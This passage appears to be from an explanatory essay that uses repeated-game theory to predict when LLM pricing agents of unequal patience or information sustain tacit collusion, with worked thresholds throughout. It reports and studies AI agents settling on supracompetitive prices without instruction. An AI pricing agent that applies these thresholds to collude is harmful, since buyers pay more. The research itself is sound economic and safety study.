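# Do unequal patience and unequal information predict when LLM pricing agents sustain tacit collusion?

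## Tacit collusion and the condition that sustains it

Tacit collusion occurs when competing firms hold their prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so or communicating with each other, because each expects the others to react if it cuts its price. Competition law usually prohibits explicit cartels but places much weaker limits on sellers who only watch one another's prices, even though the outcome may look much like that of an official cartel (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003, *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*). Interest in the subject has revived because firms now delegate pricing to software, some of which runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that takes text as input and writes text in reply. In laboratory markets, LLMs that set prices for rival sellers often end up at high prices without being told to.

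Economists explain tacit collusion with the theory of repeated games, in which the same players face the same decision again and again. In this theory, firms can sustain high prices only if each puts enough weight on future profit and can see when a rival has cheated. Simple versions give every firm the same patience and the same view of the market, but real sellers differ in both. One company may set its pricing software to maximize this quarter's profit while a competitor sets its own for the long run, and one may buy data on rivals' prices while the other does not. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that bears most directly on these differences, which paired LLMs of unequal patience and LLMs with unequal information. The theory implies less than its reputation suggests, so judging whether it predicted the results requires first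 stating exactly what it implies.

### The market

Most of the experiments use the same artificial market. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used it to study pricing programs that learn by trial and error, and Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, carried it over to LLMs. Two firms sell one product each. In every period they set their prices simultaneously, and customers then divide between firm 1, firm 2 and buying nothing. The division follows logit demand, a standard formula that turns differences in appeal into smooth market shares:

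q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / ( e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ) )

Here q₁ is the share of customers who buy from firm 1, and p₁ and p₂ are the two firms' prices. The quality of each product, a, is 2 in the standard version, and the appeal of buying nothing, a₀, is 0. The parameter μ measures how different the two products seem to buyers. If μ were close to zero, everyone would buy from the cheaper seller. At the standard value of 0.25, a small price cut wins over some customers but not all. Each unit costs 1 to make, so firm 1 earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁ per period.

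The competitive benchmark is the one-shot Nash price, at which neither firm would gain by changing its own price alone if the market opened only once. It is about 1.47, and each firm then earns 0.223. This price is well above cost because the products differ and each firm has some customers who will pay extra to stay. The joint-monopoly price, which maximises the two firms' combined profit, is about 1.92, and each firm then earns 0.337. Any price above 1.47 is supracompetitive, whatever the cause. Tacit collusion is one of several possible causes, so a supracompetitive price does not by itself establish tacit collusion.

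Both firms earn more when they both charge 1.92 than when they both charge 1.47, but each can raise its immediate profit by undercutting the other. If firm 2 charges 1.92, firm 1 earns the most in the short run by charging about 1.66. Its share rises from 36 to 62 percent of all customers and its profit rises to 0.412, while firm 2's profit falls to 0.201, less than it would have earned under ordinary competition. The undercutting figures in the table are an original calculation from the demand formula, not a published result.

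| Situation | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot Nash | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Halfway between the benchmarks | 1.70 | 1.70 | 0.304 | 0.304 |
| Joint monopoly | 1.92 | 1.92 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Firm 1 undercuts the monopoly price | 1.66 | 1.92 | 0.412 | 0.201 |

### Why a firm might not undercut

That would settle the matter if the market opened only once. In a repeated market, a firm that undercuts must also consider its future profits. How much they count depends on its discount factor, δ, which is the weight, from 0 to just under 1, that the firm puts on next period's profit relative to this period's. A firm with a δ of 0 considers only this period's profit. Ivaldi and colleagues relate δ to the interest rate per period, R, by the formula δ = 1/(1 + R), so a δ of 0.95 corresponds to an interest rate of about 5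 percent per period.

A firm's future profit also depends on what its rival does. The simplest strategy that punishes cheating is grim trigger, in which a firm charges the collusive price until someone deviates, then charges the one-shot Nash price of 1.47 for ever. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) uses this kind of permanent reversion. Once each firm expects the other to charge 1.47 for ever, 1.47 is also its own most profitable price, so neither needs a further incentive to carry out the punishment, as it would with a harsher threat.

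Write C for a firm's profit per period while both keep to the collusive price, D for its profit in the single period in which it makes the best possible undercut, and N for the one-shot Nash profit. A firm that never deviates collects C in every period, and each further period of waiting shrinks the value by another factor δ:

C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ)

A firm that deviates today collects D once and N ever after:

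D + δN + δ²N + … = D + δN / (1 − δ)

It prefers to keep to the collusive price if

C / (1 − δ) ≥ D + δN / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) removes the fractions:

C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN

Collecting the terms in δ gives δ(D − N) ≥ D − C, and therefore

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, the lowest δ at which a firm prefers keeping to a given collusive price over undercutting it. The numerator is the extra profit from undercutting for one period, and the denominator is the difference between the profit from undercutting and the profit under punishment.

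By direct calculation, the lowest δ that sustains the monopoly price in the logit market is (0.4117 − 0.3375) / (0.4117 − 0.2229), or about 0.39. Calvano and colleagues put the threshold at about 40 percent for the same market. With a δ of 0.95, the value most of these experiments use where they specify one, staying at the monopoly price of 1.92 is worth 6.75 and cheating is worth 4.65. With a δ of 0.3, staying is worth 0.482 and cheating 0.507, so the collusion can't be sustained.

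With a critical discount factor of 0.39, undercutting is profitable only if a firm discounts the future at more than 150 percent per period. Hardly any company is that impatient, especially one that reprices every day. If impatience breaks up tacit collusion in a market like this, the most likely reason is that somebody has instructed the pricing software to consider only current profits.

Each collusive price has its own critical discount factor. For a price of 1.70, halfway between the benchmarks, the same calculation gives a critical discount factor of only 0.17, and the threshold falls towards zero as the collusive price falls towards 1.47. Close to the competitive price, a firm gains almost nothing by undercutting, but losing the arrangement still costs it some profit. A fairly impatient firm can therefore still take part in collusion, but only at modest prices. The textbook case of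 two firms selling identical goods is different. Ivaldi and colleagues show that the critical discount factor there is exactly one half for every collusive price up to the monopoly price, so the firms can sustain the full monopoly price above that threshold and cannot collude at all below it. They add in a footnote that this all-or-nothing result is specific to the simple example, and that in general there is a middle range in which more patience allows higher prices. The logit duopoly follows this general pattern.

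Keppo and colleagues derive their threshold from a model that allows each firm only two prices, the collusive price and the one-shot Nash price, so a firm can cheat only by dropping to the Nash price. This simplification changes the value of the threshold, but not the finding that more patience helps sustain collusion. In the logit market, a firm that answered 1.92 with 1.47 would earn 0.368, compared with 0.412 from the best undercut, and the critical discount factor would be 0.21 instead of 0.39. Their formal model uses linear demand, so the 0.21 comes from applying their two-price assumption to the experimental market, not from their paper. Estimating how patient an agent must be, and not only whether more patience helps, therefore requires the best undercut.

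### The folk theorem, and what it leaves open

Grim trigger is one way to sustain one price. The folk theorem is the general result. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) shows roughly that, for any feasible outcome that leaves each player better off than the worst the others could force on it, some equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game produces that outcome if the players are patient enough.

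In the early proof, players threaten to punish a deviator as harshly as possible forever. Carrying out that threat may hurt the punisher as much as the deviator, so it may not be credible. Friedman instead had players punish by returning to the one-shot equilibrium, which is credible but mild, so it sustains only outcomes that give everyone more than one-shot profits. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that with two players, the full range of outcomes can be sustained even when threats must be credible. After a deviation, both players punish each other as harshly as possible for a fixed number of periods and then return to cooperation. In a pricing game, this would be a temporary price war below 1.47, which both firms would sit through because stopping early would restart it.

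The theorem also requires a game with no known last round. In a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, players have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the first. The same argument applies to a pricing game with a single one-shot equilibrium. Experimenters can avoid this problem by telling the agents that the game lasts an unknown number of rounds, as Lee (2026) does in *Who Leads and Who Collects*.

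The folk theorem gives a set of possible equilibrium outcomes, which always includes charging 1.47 in every period, but it does not predict which one will occur. Ivaldi and colleagues make the same point about industries in their report for the European Commission's competition department.

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) restricts the logit duopoly to three prices (the one-shot Nash price, the monopoly price and their midpoint) and lets each firm remember only the previous period. Even this simple game has 101 equilibria across the range of discount factors. Play mostly leads to the competitive price in 28 of them, to the midpoint in 48 and to the monopoly price in 25. Of the 28 competitive equilibria, 27 contain a grim trigger, under which firms that start at a high price stay there, but firms that start from most other points end up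 at the competitive price of 1.47 permanently. Two firms could therefore hold collusive strategies and still compete forever after a single early deviation.

The range is even wider when prices are unrestricted. By the condition above, at a δ of 0.95 grim trigger can hold both firms at any common price from just above 1.47 to about 2.3, well past the monopoly price. A sensible cartel would not aim for 2.3, but two firms already charging it would have no reason to change their prices if each was convinced that a cut would end the arrangement.

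### Direction, level and mechanism

This is why it is too coarse to ask only whether the theory predicted an experiment's result. A prediction of direction succeeds if prices move the right way when one condition changes and the others stay fixed, for instance if they fall when one of two patient firms becomes impatient or can no longer see its rival's prices. Strictly, the theory predicts that the set of prices firms can sustain will shrink, and predicting a lower actual price takes an extra assumption. Predictions of direction are also the easiest to confirm by accident. An agent instructed to maximise today's profit will price slightly below its rival, and the average price will fall, whether or not any agent is threatening to retaliate.

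If both firms have a δ of 0, the theory predicts a single equilibrium price of 1.47, and an experiment that finds any other price contradicts it. If both have a δ of 0.95, the theory is compatible with almost any price an experimenter is likely to see, so a price of 1.80 between two patient agents does little to confirm its predictions about price levels. Intermediate values of δ would give a better test, because each implies a ceiling on the price that grim trigger can sustain.

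Calvano and colleagues argue that high prices alone do not prove collusion, which also requires a scheme of reward and punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable. They cite an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which learning programs that chose output instead of price held output below the competitive level, which raises prices. Programs with no memory and no concern for the future reduced output even further, although they could not have been punishing anybody. More likely, they had failed to learn which output was most profitable for them. To establish the mechanism, an experimenter has to force one agent to cut its price, then check whether the other retaliates and whether the cut proves unprofitable.

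Keppo and colleagues take the opposite view and acknowledge that their experiments do not identify how LLM agents collude. They argue that high prices hurt buyers whatever the cause, and that antitrust authorities can't observe what executives are thinking either. That is a fair point about harm, but it doesn't help with prediction. Removing an agent's view of its rival should lower prices if fear of retaliation keeps them high, but it might have no effect, or even raise prices, if the agents never discovered that cutting prices is profitable. Calvano and colleagues add that the cause matters in practice because firms would soon get rid of software that grossly failed to optimise.

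### How an LLM pricing experiment works

Later experiments follow the design of Fish and colleagues. Each firm has its own LLM pricing agent, which the experimenters query anew in each of 300 periods. The LLM has no memory between queries, so the prompt must contain everything the agent is to consider. It includes a general instruction, in lay terms, that the top priority is to maximise the user's long-run profit, along with the unit cost and a passage discouraging absurdly high prices. It also includes a market history of both firms' prices and the agent's own sales and profit over the last 100 periods, and the plans and insights the agent wrote in the previous period. The agent explains its reasoning, writes new plans and insights for the next period, and sets a price. A program then enters both prices into the demand formula and adds the results to the history.

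That text deliberately omits several things. The agent never sees the demand formula, so it cannot calculate 1.47 or 1.92 and must infer from experience what a price change does. It isn't told that its competitor is a machine, and its instructions don't mention retaliation or suggest avoiding price wars. The two agents can communicate only through their prices.

Later experiments vary this setup. Keppo and colleagues add a line that gives the discount factor as a number and use an open model small enough to run locally (a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1). They stop a run once the two prices have stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 consecutive periods, or after 1,000 periods. Lee shows the agents only the last 20 periods and limits the plan and the insight to 40 words each. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) give each agent even less information, only both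 firms' prices from the previous period and its own cumulative profit. This is still enough for grim trigger. An agent can charge the collusive price if both firms did so in the previous period and the competitive price otherwise, so after any deviation it charges the competitive price permanently.

The hidden demand formula weakens the link to the theory more than the short memory does. The no-deviation condition describes a firm that knows what it would earn by undercutting its rival and chooses not to. An LLM agent may not know this, because it may never have tried undercutting. Keppo and colleagues tested whether their model could find a good price from experience by making it a monopolist and hiding the formula. In the run they describe, it settled within 1 percent of the optimum by period 224. This is only partly reassuring, because a monopolist's market is stable, while an agent in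 a duopoly must learn from sales figures that shift whenever its rival experiments.

### Two measures that can disagree

Researchers report the outcome of these experiments in two main ways. Price elevation is the percentage by which the average price exceeds the one-shot Nash price. The collusion index, written Δ, comes from Calvano and colleagues and uses profit instead:

Δ = (average profit − one-shot Nash profit) / (joint-monopoly profit − one-shot Nash profit)

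A Δ of 0 means firms earn the profits they would under one-shot competition, and a Δ of 1 means they earn monopoly profits.

Price elevation and Δ both rise between the two benchmarks, but at different rates. Profit climbs steeply at first and flattens near the monopoly price, so the midpoint price in Eschenbaum and Meylahn's three-price game already yields a Δ of 0.70. When two firms both charge 1.80, price elevation is 22 percent, compared with 31 percent at the monopoly price, and Δ is about 0.9.

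As prices rise above the monopoly level, elevation keeps growing but Δ falls, because so many customers buy nothing. Prices exceeded the monopoly level in some of the runs of Fish and colleagues. When Keppo and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-5-mini, a closed model from OpenAI, two patient agents settled at an average price of 2.312, an elevation of 57 percent. If both charge that price, the demand formula gives each a profit of 0.239 and a Δ of only about 0.14. This pair looks far more collusive than two firms at 1.80 when measured by elevation, even though its Δ is barely above the competitive level. At a common price of 2.35, Δ would be zero, as it is under competition.

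Lee ran into the same problem in markets with four firms. Sellers running OpenAI's GPT-5-nano captured none of the monopoly gain, so a reader who saw only Δ would have thought they were competing fiercely, but their prices had drifted above the monopoly level. Lee therefore reports a price index next to Δ, using the same formula with prices in place of profits. Elevation is also hard to compare across markets, because the benchmarks change with the number of sellers. In Lee's four-firm market, the one-shot Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05, so full monopoly is an elevation of 54 percent, against 31 percent with two firms. An elevation of 30 percent is therefore close to the monopoly level in a duopoly but only a little over halfway there in a market of four.

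## What the theory predicts when firms differ in patience

Most models of collusion assume that all firms have the same discount factor, which simplifies the algebra. Obara and Zincenko (2017), in *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms*, call this assumption unrealistic and give two reasons why firms' patience might differ. A firm that borrows at a higher interest rate values future profit less. Managers may also discount the future more heavily than their company's borrowing costs justify, for instance if their pay depends on the current share price.

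The simplest prediction for unequally patient firms is that the least patient one determines whether they can sustain collusion. The no-deviation condition must hold for each firm separately, because a collusive price lasts only if no firm wants to undercut it. Keppo and colleagues prove a version of this for two sellers, who can sustain a given price if and only if both have at least the critical discount factor for that price. If the threshold is 0.39, sellers with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.50 can sustain the price, but sellers with 0.95 and 0.30 can't.

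Keppo and colleagues conclude that heterogeneity in patience undermines collusion, but this depends on which pairs of firms are compared. If two firms both have a δ of 0.50, raising one to 0.95 makes the pair more unequal but makes no price harder to sustain. If both start at 0.60, changing one to 0.90 and the other to 0.30 leaves the average the same, but collusion fails because 0.30 is below the threshold. Their experiment replaces a patient agent with a myopic one, which both lowers the average and widens the gap.

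The prediction also holds fixed the target price and the division of the market, though firms might be able to change both. A lower target price requires less patience. The model splits the market equally whenever the two firms charge the same price.

### Giving the impatient firm a larger share

Market shares matter most when firms sell identical goods. Let Π be the profit that all the firms together earn per period at the collusive price, and let sᵢ be firm i's share of the market. If firm i undercuts by a tiny amount, it takes every customer and earns Π once. After that it earns nothing, because the one-shot Nash price for identical goods equals cost. It therefore keeps to the collusive price if

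sᵢΠ / (1 − δᵢ) ≥ Π

Π cancels, which leaves

sᵢ ≥ 1 − δᵢ

An impatient firm needs a large share of the market to stay loyal, while a patient one will settle for a small share. The shares of n firms must add up to 1, so adding the n conditions together gives

1 ≥ n − (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ)

or, rearranged, an average discount factor of at least (n − 1)/n. Two firms need an average of one half, and three need two thirds.

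Suppose one firm has a δ of 0.95 and the other has 0.30, so the average is 0.625, which is above one half. Under an equal split, the impatient firm's share is worth 0.5Π / 0.7, or 0.71Π, which is less than the Π it could take by undercutting today. Collusion fails, as the simple claim predicts. But with 70 percent of the market, the impatient firm's share is worth exactly Π, so it has nothing to gain from undercutting. The patient firm keeps 30 percent, worth 6Π, and would have accepted as little as 5 percent.

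Obara and Zincenko show that if the average discount factor falls strictly below (n − 1)/n, the competitive outcome prevails in every period of every equilibrium, whether or not firms use grim trigger. In their model, unequal patience does not in itself discourage collusion, because only the average matters. But when firms have limited capacity, a higher collusive price requires a higher average discount factor, and firms that can't sustain the monopoly price may still sustain a lower one.

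A completely myopic firm, with a δ of 0, will collude only if it gets the entire market, and no rival with a δ below 1 will accept a share of zero forever. So one such firm prevents collusion among sellers of identical goods, however patient the others are.

### Agreeing on the shares

The share condition allows a range of divisions, and in the example the impatient firm could have anything from 70 to 95 percent. Harrington (1989), in *Collusion among asymmetric firms*, has the firms bargain over prices and shares. He uses the Nash bargaining solution, which is the agreement that maximises the product of the firms' gains. If both discount factors exceed one half, the firms split the market equally even when one is much more patient than the other.

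Andersson (2006), in *Bargaining in Collusive Markets*, calls this symmetry surprising and traces it to Harrington's restriction to agreements that stay the same in every period. A firm that earns π per period then values the agreement at π / (1 − δ), so its discount factor only multiplies its profit by a constant. That constant doesn't change which division maximizes the product of the firms' values, so patience affects the bargaining only when an equal split would violate a firm's share condition.

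Andersson instead has the firms take turns making offers before the market opens, and delay is costly. An impatient firm accepts worse terms to settle sooner, but it also needs a larger share to have reason to keep the agreement afterwards. Suppose a firm with a δ of 0.95 makes the first offer. By Andersson's formulas, a rival with a δ of 0.90 gets 31 percent of the market, and a rival with a δ of about 0.82 gets 18 percent. Below that point, the share condition determines the split and the rival's share rises again, reaching 70 percent at a δ of 0.30.

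These negotiations can fail in practice. Andersson cites a survey by Levenstein and Suslow in which bargaining problems ended about a quarter of cartel episodes, more than secret cheating did. Paying the impatient firm in cash rather than customers doesn't always help either. Hattori (2021), in *Profit-Sharing vs Price-Fixing Collusion with Heterogeneous Firms*, finds that when the lower-cost firm is also more patient, fixing prices without side payments can be the only sustainable form of collusion.

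Applying any of this to tacit collusion raises a more basic problem. Obara and Zincenko assume that firms charging the same price divide the market through communication, and Andersson describes the subject as explicit collusion. Two sellers of identical goods who only watch each other's prices have no obvious way to send 70 percent of the customers to one of them.

### Trading profit over time

Two firms with different discount factors can also both gain by trading payoffs across time, as Lehrer and Pauzner (1999) show in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*. In the running example, an equal split forever is worth 0.71Π to the impatient firm and 10Π to the patient one. If the impatient firm instead took the whole market in the first period and the patient firm took it in every later period, these values would rise to Π and 19Π.

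In the second period, the impatient firm undercuts because it has already had its reward and expects nothing more. Lehrer and Pauzner find that many such trades cannot be part of an equilibrium, no matter how patient the players are, even when each trade leaves every player better off than their guaranteed minimum.

A partial version works. *Leader-Driven Collusion* (Ortner, 2026) studies one patient firm and several equally impatient rivals selling identical goods. In the arrangements that favour the rivals, they first take the whole market, and later each drops to a share of 1 − δ, the minimum that keeps it from undercutting. By Ortner's formula, the patient firm in the running example would go up to 34 periods without a sale before it preferred to undercut.

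Arrangements that favour the patient firm run in the opposite order if there are at least three firms. The patient firm starts with the whole market while prices climb to the monopoly level, and its rivals receive their shares later. Early prices have to be low because a rival with no sales today will wait for its future share only if it would gain little by undercutting now. Ortner connects this pattern to the vitamin cartels, some of which promised smaller members growing shares, and to US Steel. US Steel's share fell from about 50 to 41 percent during the period when the government accused it of monopolising the market. The courts treated the fall as evidence of competition, but in Ortner's model a leader's share can also decline under collusion.

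Liu (2024), in *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors*, shows that firms can recover more of the gains if some publish their prices before others within the same period. A firm that publishes first has little reason to cut its price, because a later firm can undercut it before anybody buys. An impatient firm with no future sales to expect can therefore publish first without endangering the collusion. In Liu's solution, the impatient firms start with the largest shares and gradually cede them to the patient ones, while the market price stays at the monopoly level. This works even for two firms whose discount factors average less than one half, which couldn't collude at all if they set prices simultaneously.

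LLM pricing agents in the standard experiment can't use this device because they set prices simultaneously. They also can't bargain over shares. But their products are not identical, which changes the problem considerably.

### Why differentiated goods leave more room

In the logit market, the critical discount factor falls towards zero as the collusive price approaches the one-shot Nash price, because of the shape of each firm's profit curve. This does not happen in the market for identical goods.

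At the Nash price of 1.47, each firm is at the top of its own profit curve, where the curve is flat and a small change in its own price costs it almost nothing. Suppose both firms raise their prices by a small amount ε. Each gains from the other's increase, because some of the other's customers switch to it. This gain is proportional to ε. What a firm could add by undercutting depends on how far it is from the top of its own profit curve, and near a flat top that amount is proportional to ε². For the standard logit parameters, the two quantities are

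C − N ≈ 0.42ε and D − C ≈ 0.32ε²

where C, D and N are again the profits from colluding, undercutting and one-shot competition. Putting these into the formula for the critical discount factor gives

δ ≥ 0.32ε² / (0.32ε² + 0.42ε) ≈ 0.75ε

The required δ goes to zero as ε does, so any firm with a positive δ, however small, can sustain some price above Nash. At a common price of 1.50, undercutting would raise profit by 0.0002 once and lower it by 0.011 in every later period, so a δ of 0.02 is enough. The thresholds in the table and the other logit figures in this discussion are original calculations from the demand formula.

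| Common price of both firms | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|
| 1.50 | 0.02 |
| 1.60 | 0.10 |
| 1.70 | 0.17 |
| 1.84 | 0.30 |
| 1.92 (joint monopoly) | 0.39 |

The pair with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.30 can't sustain a price of 1.92, but it can sustain 1.84. The least patient firm still constrains the outcome, but now by capping the price rather than by determining whether the firms collude at all.

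The pair can do better still if the two firms charge different prices. Suppose the patient firm charges 1.95 and the impatient one 1.85. The impatient firm then sells to 45 percent of customers and the patient one to 30 percent. The impatient firm needs a δ of only 0.19 to keep colluding at these prices, and the patient firm needs about 0.60. Their combined profit is 99 percent of what a monopolist would earn. The patient firm makes the same concession as with the 70 percent share, but nobody has to negotiate it because the price difference divides the buyers.

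In the standard market, moderate impatience in one firm should make very little difference to the prices the pair can sustain. Near-monopoly profits remain possible even at a δ of 0.30, which corresponds to an interest rate of 233 percent per period. Only values close to zero reduce the sustainable price sharply. If an experiment found that prices fell steadily as one agent's δ dropped from 0.95 to 0.50, the result would match the direction people associate with the theory, but the theory would not explain it, because the monopoly price remains sustainable throughout that range.

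### When one firm ignores the future

The argument about small price increases no longer applies when δ is exactly 0. A myopic firm undercuts whenever that raises its current profit, and no threat or promise about the future affects its decision.

*Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) provides the theory for this case. Short-run players care only about the current period, long-run players care about the future, and everyone can see what happened before. In any equilibrium, the short-run players choose a best response to what they expect the others to do in that period. The long-run players can base their actions on the past, but only outcomes on the short-run players' best-response curve are possible.

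How restrictive this is depends on the shape of the short-run player's best-response curve. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where players move simultaneously, cheating is the best response to either move. Fudenberg and colleagues observe that the short-run player therefore cheats in every round, and so the long-run player does too.

Keppo and colleagues' two-price model has this structure. A myopic firm will choose the Nash price in every period because it always brings more current profit than the collusive price, and a patient rival can do no better than match it. Their model, applied to a patient firm and a myopic one, predicts that both will charge 1.47.

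That prediction comes from the two-price restriction, though. When firms can choose any price, a myopic firm's best response depends on its rival's price. If the rival charges more, some of the rival's customers become easier to win, and the myopic firm earns the most by raising its own price by a smaller amount. A patient firm can take advantage of this by consistently charging a high price. The myopic firm will raise its price as long as it expects the high price to continue, which it could infer from last period's price.

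### The leader price

The price a firm would choose if it knew that its rival would simply best-respond to it is the leader price, which economists also call the Stackelberg price. To find it, let firm 1 be patient and firm 2 myopic. Firm 2 maximises its current profit, (p₂ − 1)q₂. Under logit demand, raising p₂ slightly reduces q₂ at the rate q₂(1 − q₂)/μ, so the best price satisfies

q₂ − (p₂ − 1)q₂(1 − q₂)/μ = 0

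which simplifies to

p₂ = 1 + μ / (1 − q₂)

Firm 2's margin over cost is larger when its share is larger. If firm 1 raises its price, firm 2 gains share and raises its own price too, at the rate

r = q₁q₂ / (1 − q₂)

Near the Nash price r is 0.42, so a patient firm that adds 10 cents can expect its myopic rival to add about 4.

Firm 1 takes this into account when it chooses p₁. It loses some customers by charging more, but gets some of them back because firm 2 becomes more expensive as well. Its best price satisfies

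(p₁ − 1) × [(1 − q₁) − r q₂] / μ = 1

Without the term r q₂, this would be the ordinary best-response condition, and both firms would charge 1.47. With it, the two equations give p₁ = 1.638 and p₂ = 1.545. At these prices, firm 1's share is 37 percent and firm 2's is 54 percent. Substituting these prices back gives r = 0.438 and a bracket of 0.392, and 0.638 × 0.392 / 0.25 = 1, which confirms the solution.

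| Situation | Patient firm's price | Myopic firm's price | Patient firm's profit | Myopic firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot Nash | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Patient firm charges the leader price | 1.638 | 1.545 | 0.237 | 0.295 |
| Patient firm cuts its price for one period | 1.504 | 1.545 | 0.254 | 0.233 |

The last row is there because the patient firm has a temptation of its own. Once the myopic firm expects 1.638 and charges 1.545, the patient firm would earn the most that period by dropping to about 1.50. Suppose that after such a cut the myopic firm expects the Nash price from then on. It will charge 1.47, and the patient firm will have lost its advantage. The patient firm compares a one-time gain of 0.0163 with a loss of 0.0143 in every later period, so its critical discount factor is

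δ ≥ 0.0163 / (0.0163 + 0.0143) ≈ 0.53

A patient agent with a δ of 0.95 is well above this threshold. That threshold exceeds the 0.39 that two equal firms need for the full monopoly price, because the patient firm gains so little from leading. Its profit rises 6 percent over the Nash level, while its myopic rival's rises 32 percent.

The two prices average 1.59, which is 8 percent above the Nash price of 1.47, and the collusion index is about 0.38. So in this market the theory allows prices moderately above Nash when a patient firm meets a completely myopic one. The identical-goods model and Keppo and colleagues' two-price model both rule out collusion in this case. Keppo and colleagues observed an average price of 1.62 in their mixed pairs, which is much closer to the leader outcome than to the Nash price.

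Still, the leader outcome is only one of several equilibria, and both firms charging 1.47 forever is another. With a δ of 0.95 and the same threat of a return to Nash, the patient firm could sustain any price from 1.47 to about 1.79, with the myopic firm charging up to about 1.61 in response. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium the single long-run player prefers is a natural candidate, and they cite work on reputation that supports it when rivals are slightly unsure of that player's motives. This is a reasonable argument for 1.638, but it requires an extra assumption about which equilibrium the firms will reach.

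The leader outcome also depends on a different mechanism from collusion between two patient firms. The myopic firm chooses 1.545 because that is its most profitable price that period, not because it fears retaliation. Only the patient firm holds back from a profitable price cut, because it expects its rival's price to fall afterwards. An experimenter could test this by fixing the patient agent's price at several levels and recording the other agent's prices. For every 10-cent increase in the patient agent's price, a myopic agent that best-responds should raise its own by about 4 cents, whereas an agent that always prices just below its rival should raise its own by nearly 10.

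## What the theory predicts when firms differ in information

No matter how patient a firm is, it has no reason to resist undercutting its rival if the rival will never find out. The conditions derived so far assume that both firms see every price the other has charged, but many sellers know much less. Industrial suppliers often negotiate prices privately with each customer. Keppo and colleagues give the example of NielsenIQ, a data company that sells detailed prices by retailer and product to premium clients but only figures for whole categories to standard clients.

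A firm may also lack other facts, such as its rival's costs, the current state of demand or how much its rival cares about the future. Economists model each of these gaps separately, and the models predict different effects on prices. Missing information usually makes collusion harder, but in some settings it only causes occasional price wars, and in others it makes collusion easier. The theory's prediction for an experiment therefore depends on which facts the experimenter hides.

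### The chance of getting caught

Keppo and colleagues model differences in data access by adding to grim trigger a probability ρ that a firm detects its rival's price cut. ρ ranges from 0, where the firm sees no cuts, to 1, where it sees them all. If the firm detects a cut, both firms charge the one-shot Nash price forever. Otherwise, collusion continues.

Let G be the extra profit from undercutting for one period (D − C in the earlier notation), and let L be the profit a firm loses in each period of punishment (C − N). A firm that undercuts gains G today. With probability ρ it then loses L in every later period, a loss worth δL / (1 − δ) today. It therefore keeps to the collusive price if

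G ≤ ρδL / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ G / (G + ρL)

When ρ is 1, the threshold equals the earlier critical discount factor, because G + L equals D − N. When ρ is 0, the threshold is 1, which no firm can reach. A firm whose undercut goes unpunished could undercut again in the next period, but it would face the same gamble each time, so the threshold stays the same.

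At the monopoly price in the logit market, G is 0.074 and L is 0.115. These and the other logit figures below are original calculations from the demand formula.

| Chance that the rival detects an undercut | Lowest δ that sustains the monopoly price |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.39 |
| 50% | 0.56 |
| 25% | 0.72 |
| 10% | 0.87 |
| 5% | 0.93 |
| 1% | 0.98 |

Solving for ρ instead gives the least monitoring that firms of a given patience need:

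ρ ≥ G(1 − δ) / (δL)

At a δ of 0.95, the minimum detection chance that sustains the monopoly price is 3.4 percent. The monopoly price would therefore be sustainable even if a cheater undercut for an average of 29 periods before its rival noticed. A detection chance of 1.1 percent is enough to sustain a price of 1.70. With Keppo and colleagues' two-price restriction, 1.4 percent would sustain the monopoly price.

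Patient firms therefore hardly need to see each other's prices to sustain collusion. If two patient agents lost half their price data and their prices fell by a third, the direction would match the theory, but this model could not explain the fall.

Each firm's condition contains its rival's ρ. If firm 1 sees every price and firm 2 sees none, firm 1 can cheat undetected, while firm 1 would see any price cut by firm 2. The model therefore predicts that the better-informed firm will undercut. It also predicts that two equally patient firms with poor data will sustain collusion no better than a pair in which only one has poor data. In the model, unequal information does not itself make collusion harder, and the same was true of unequal patience.

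Differences in patience and in information can offset each other. Suppose one firm has a δ of 0.95 and the other 0.50, and one of them always detects an undercut while the other detects it only 5 percent of the time. If the patient firm has the better information, the pair can sustain the monopoly price. The impatient firm needs a δ of only 0.39, because its rival would always detect an undercut, and the patient firm needs 0.93. If the impatient firm has the better information, the differences between the firms are just as large, but the impatient firm now needs a δ of 0.93 and falls far short. The highest common price the pair can sustain is then about 1.53.

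### False alarms and price wars

Keppo and colleagues assume that firms never wrongly suspect a rival. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied cartels that have to police themselves when demand is uncertain. In their market, firms choose how much to produce and can't see each other's output. They all see the market price, but it depends on both total output and random demand, so a low price may mean that a firm overproduced or that demand was weak.

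In the lecture notes *Repeated Games II*, Levin (2006) describes the strategy they propose. Firms hold back output until the price falls below a trigger level, then produce the ordinary competitive amount for a fixed number of periods, and then return to collusion. No firm cheats in this equilibrium, so every price war follows weak demand. The firms must still fight these wars, because otherwise they could cheat without being punished. A lower trigger sets off fewer wars but makes cheating more tempting. Longer wars deter cheating better but cost more profit.

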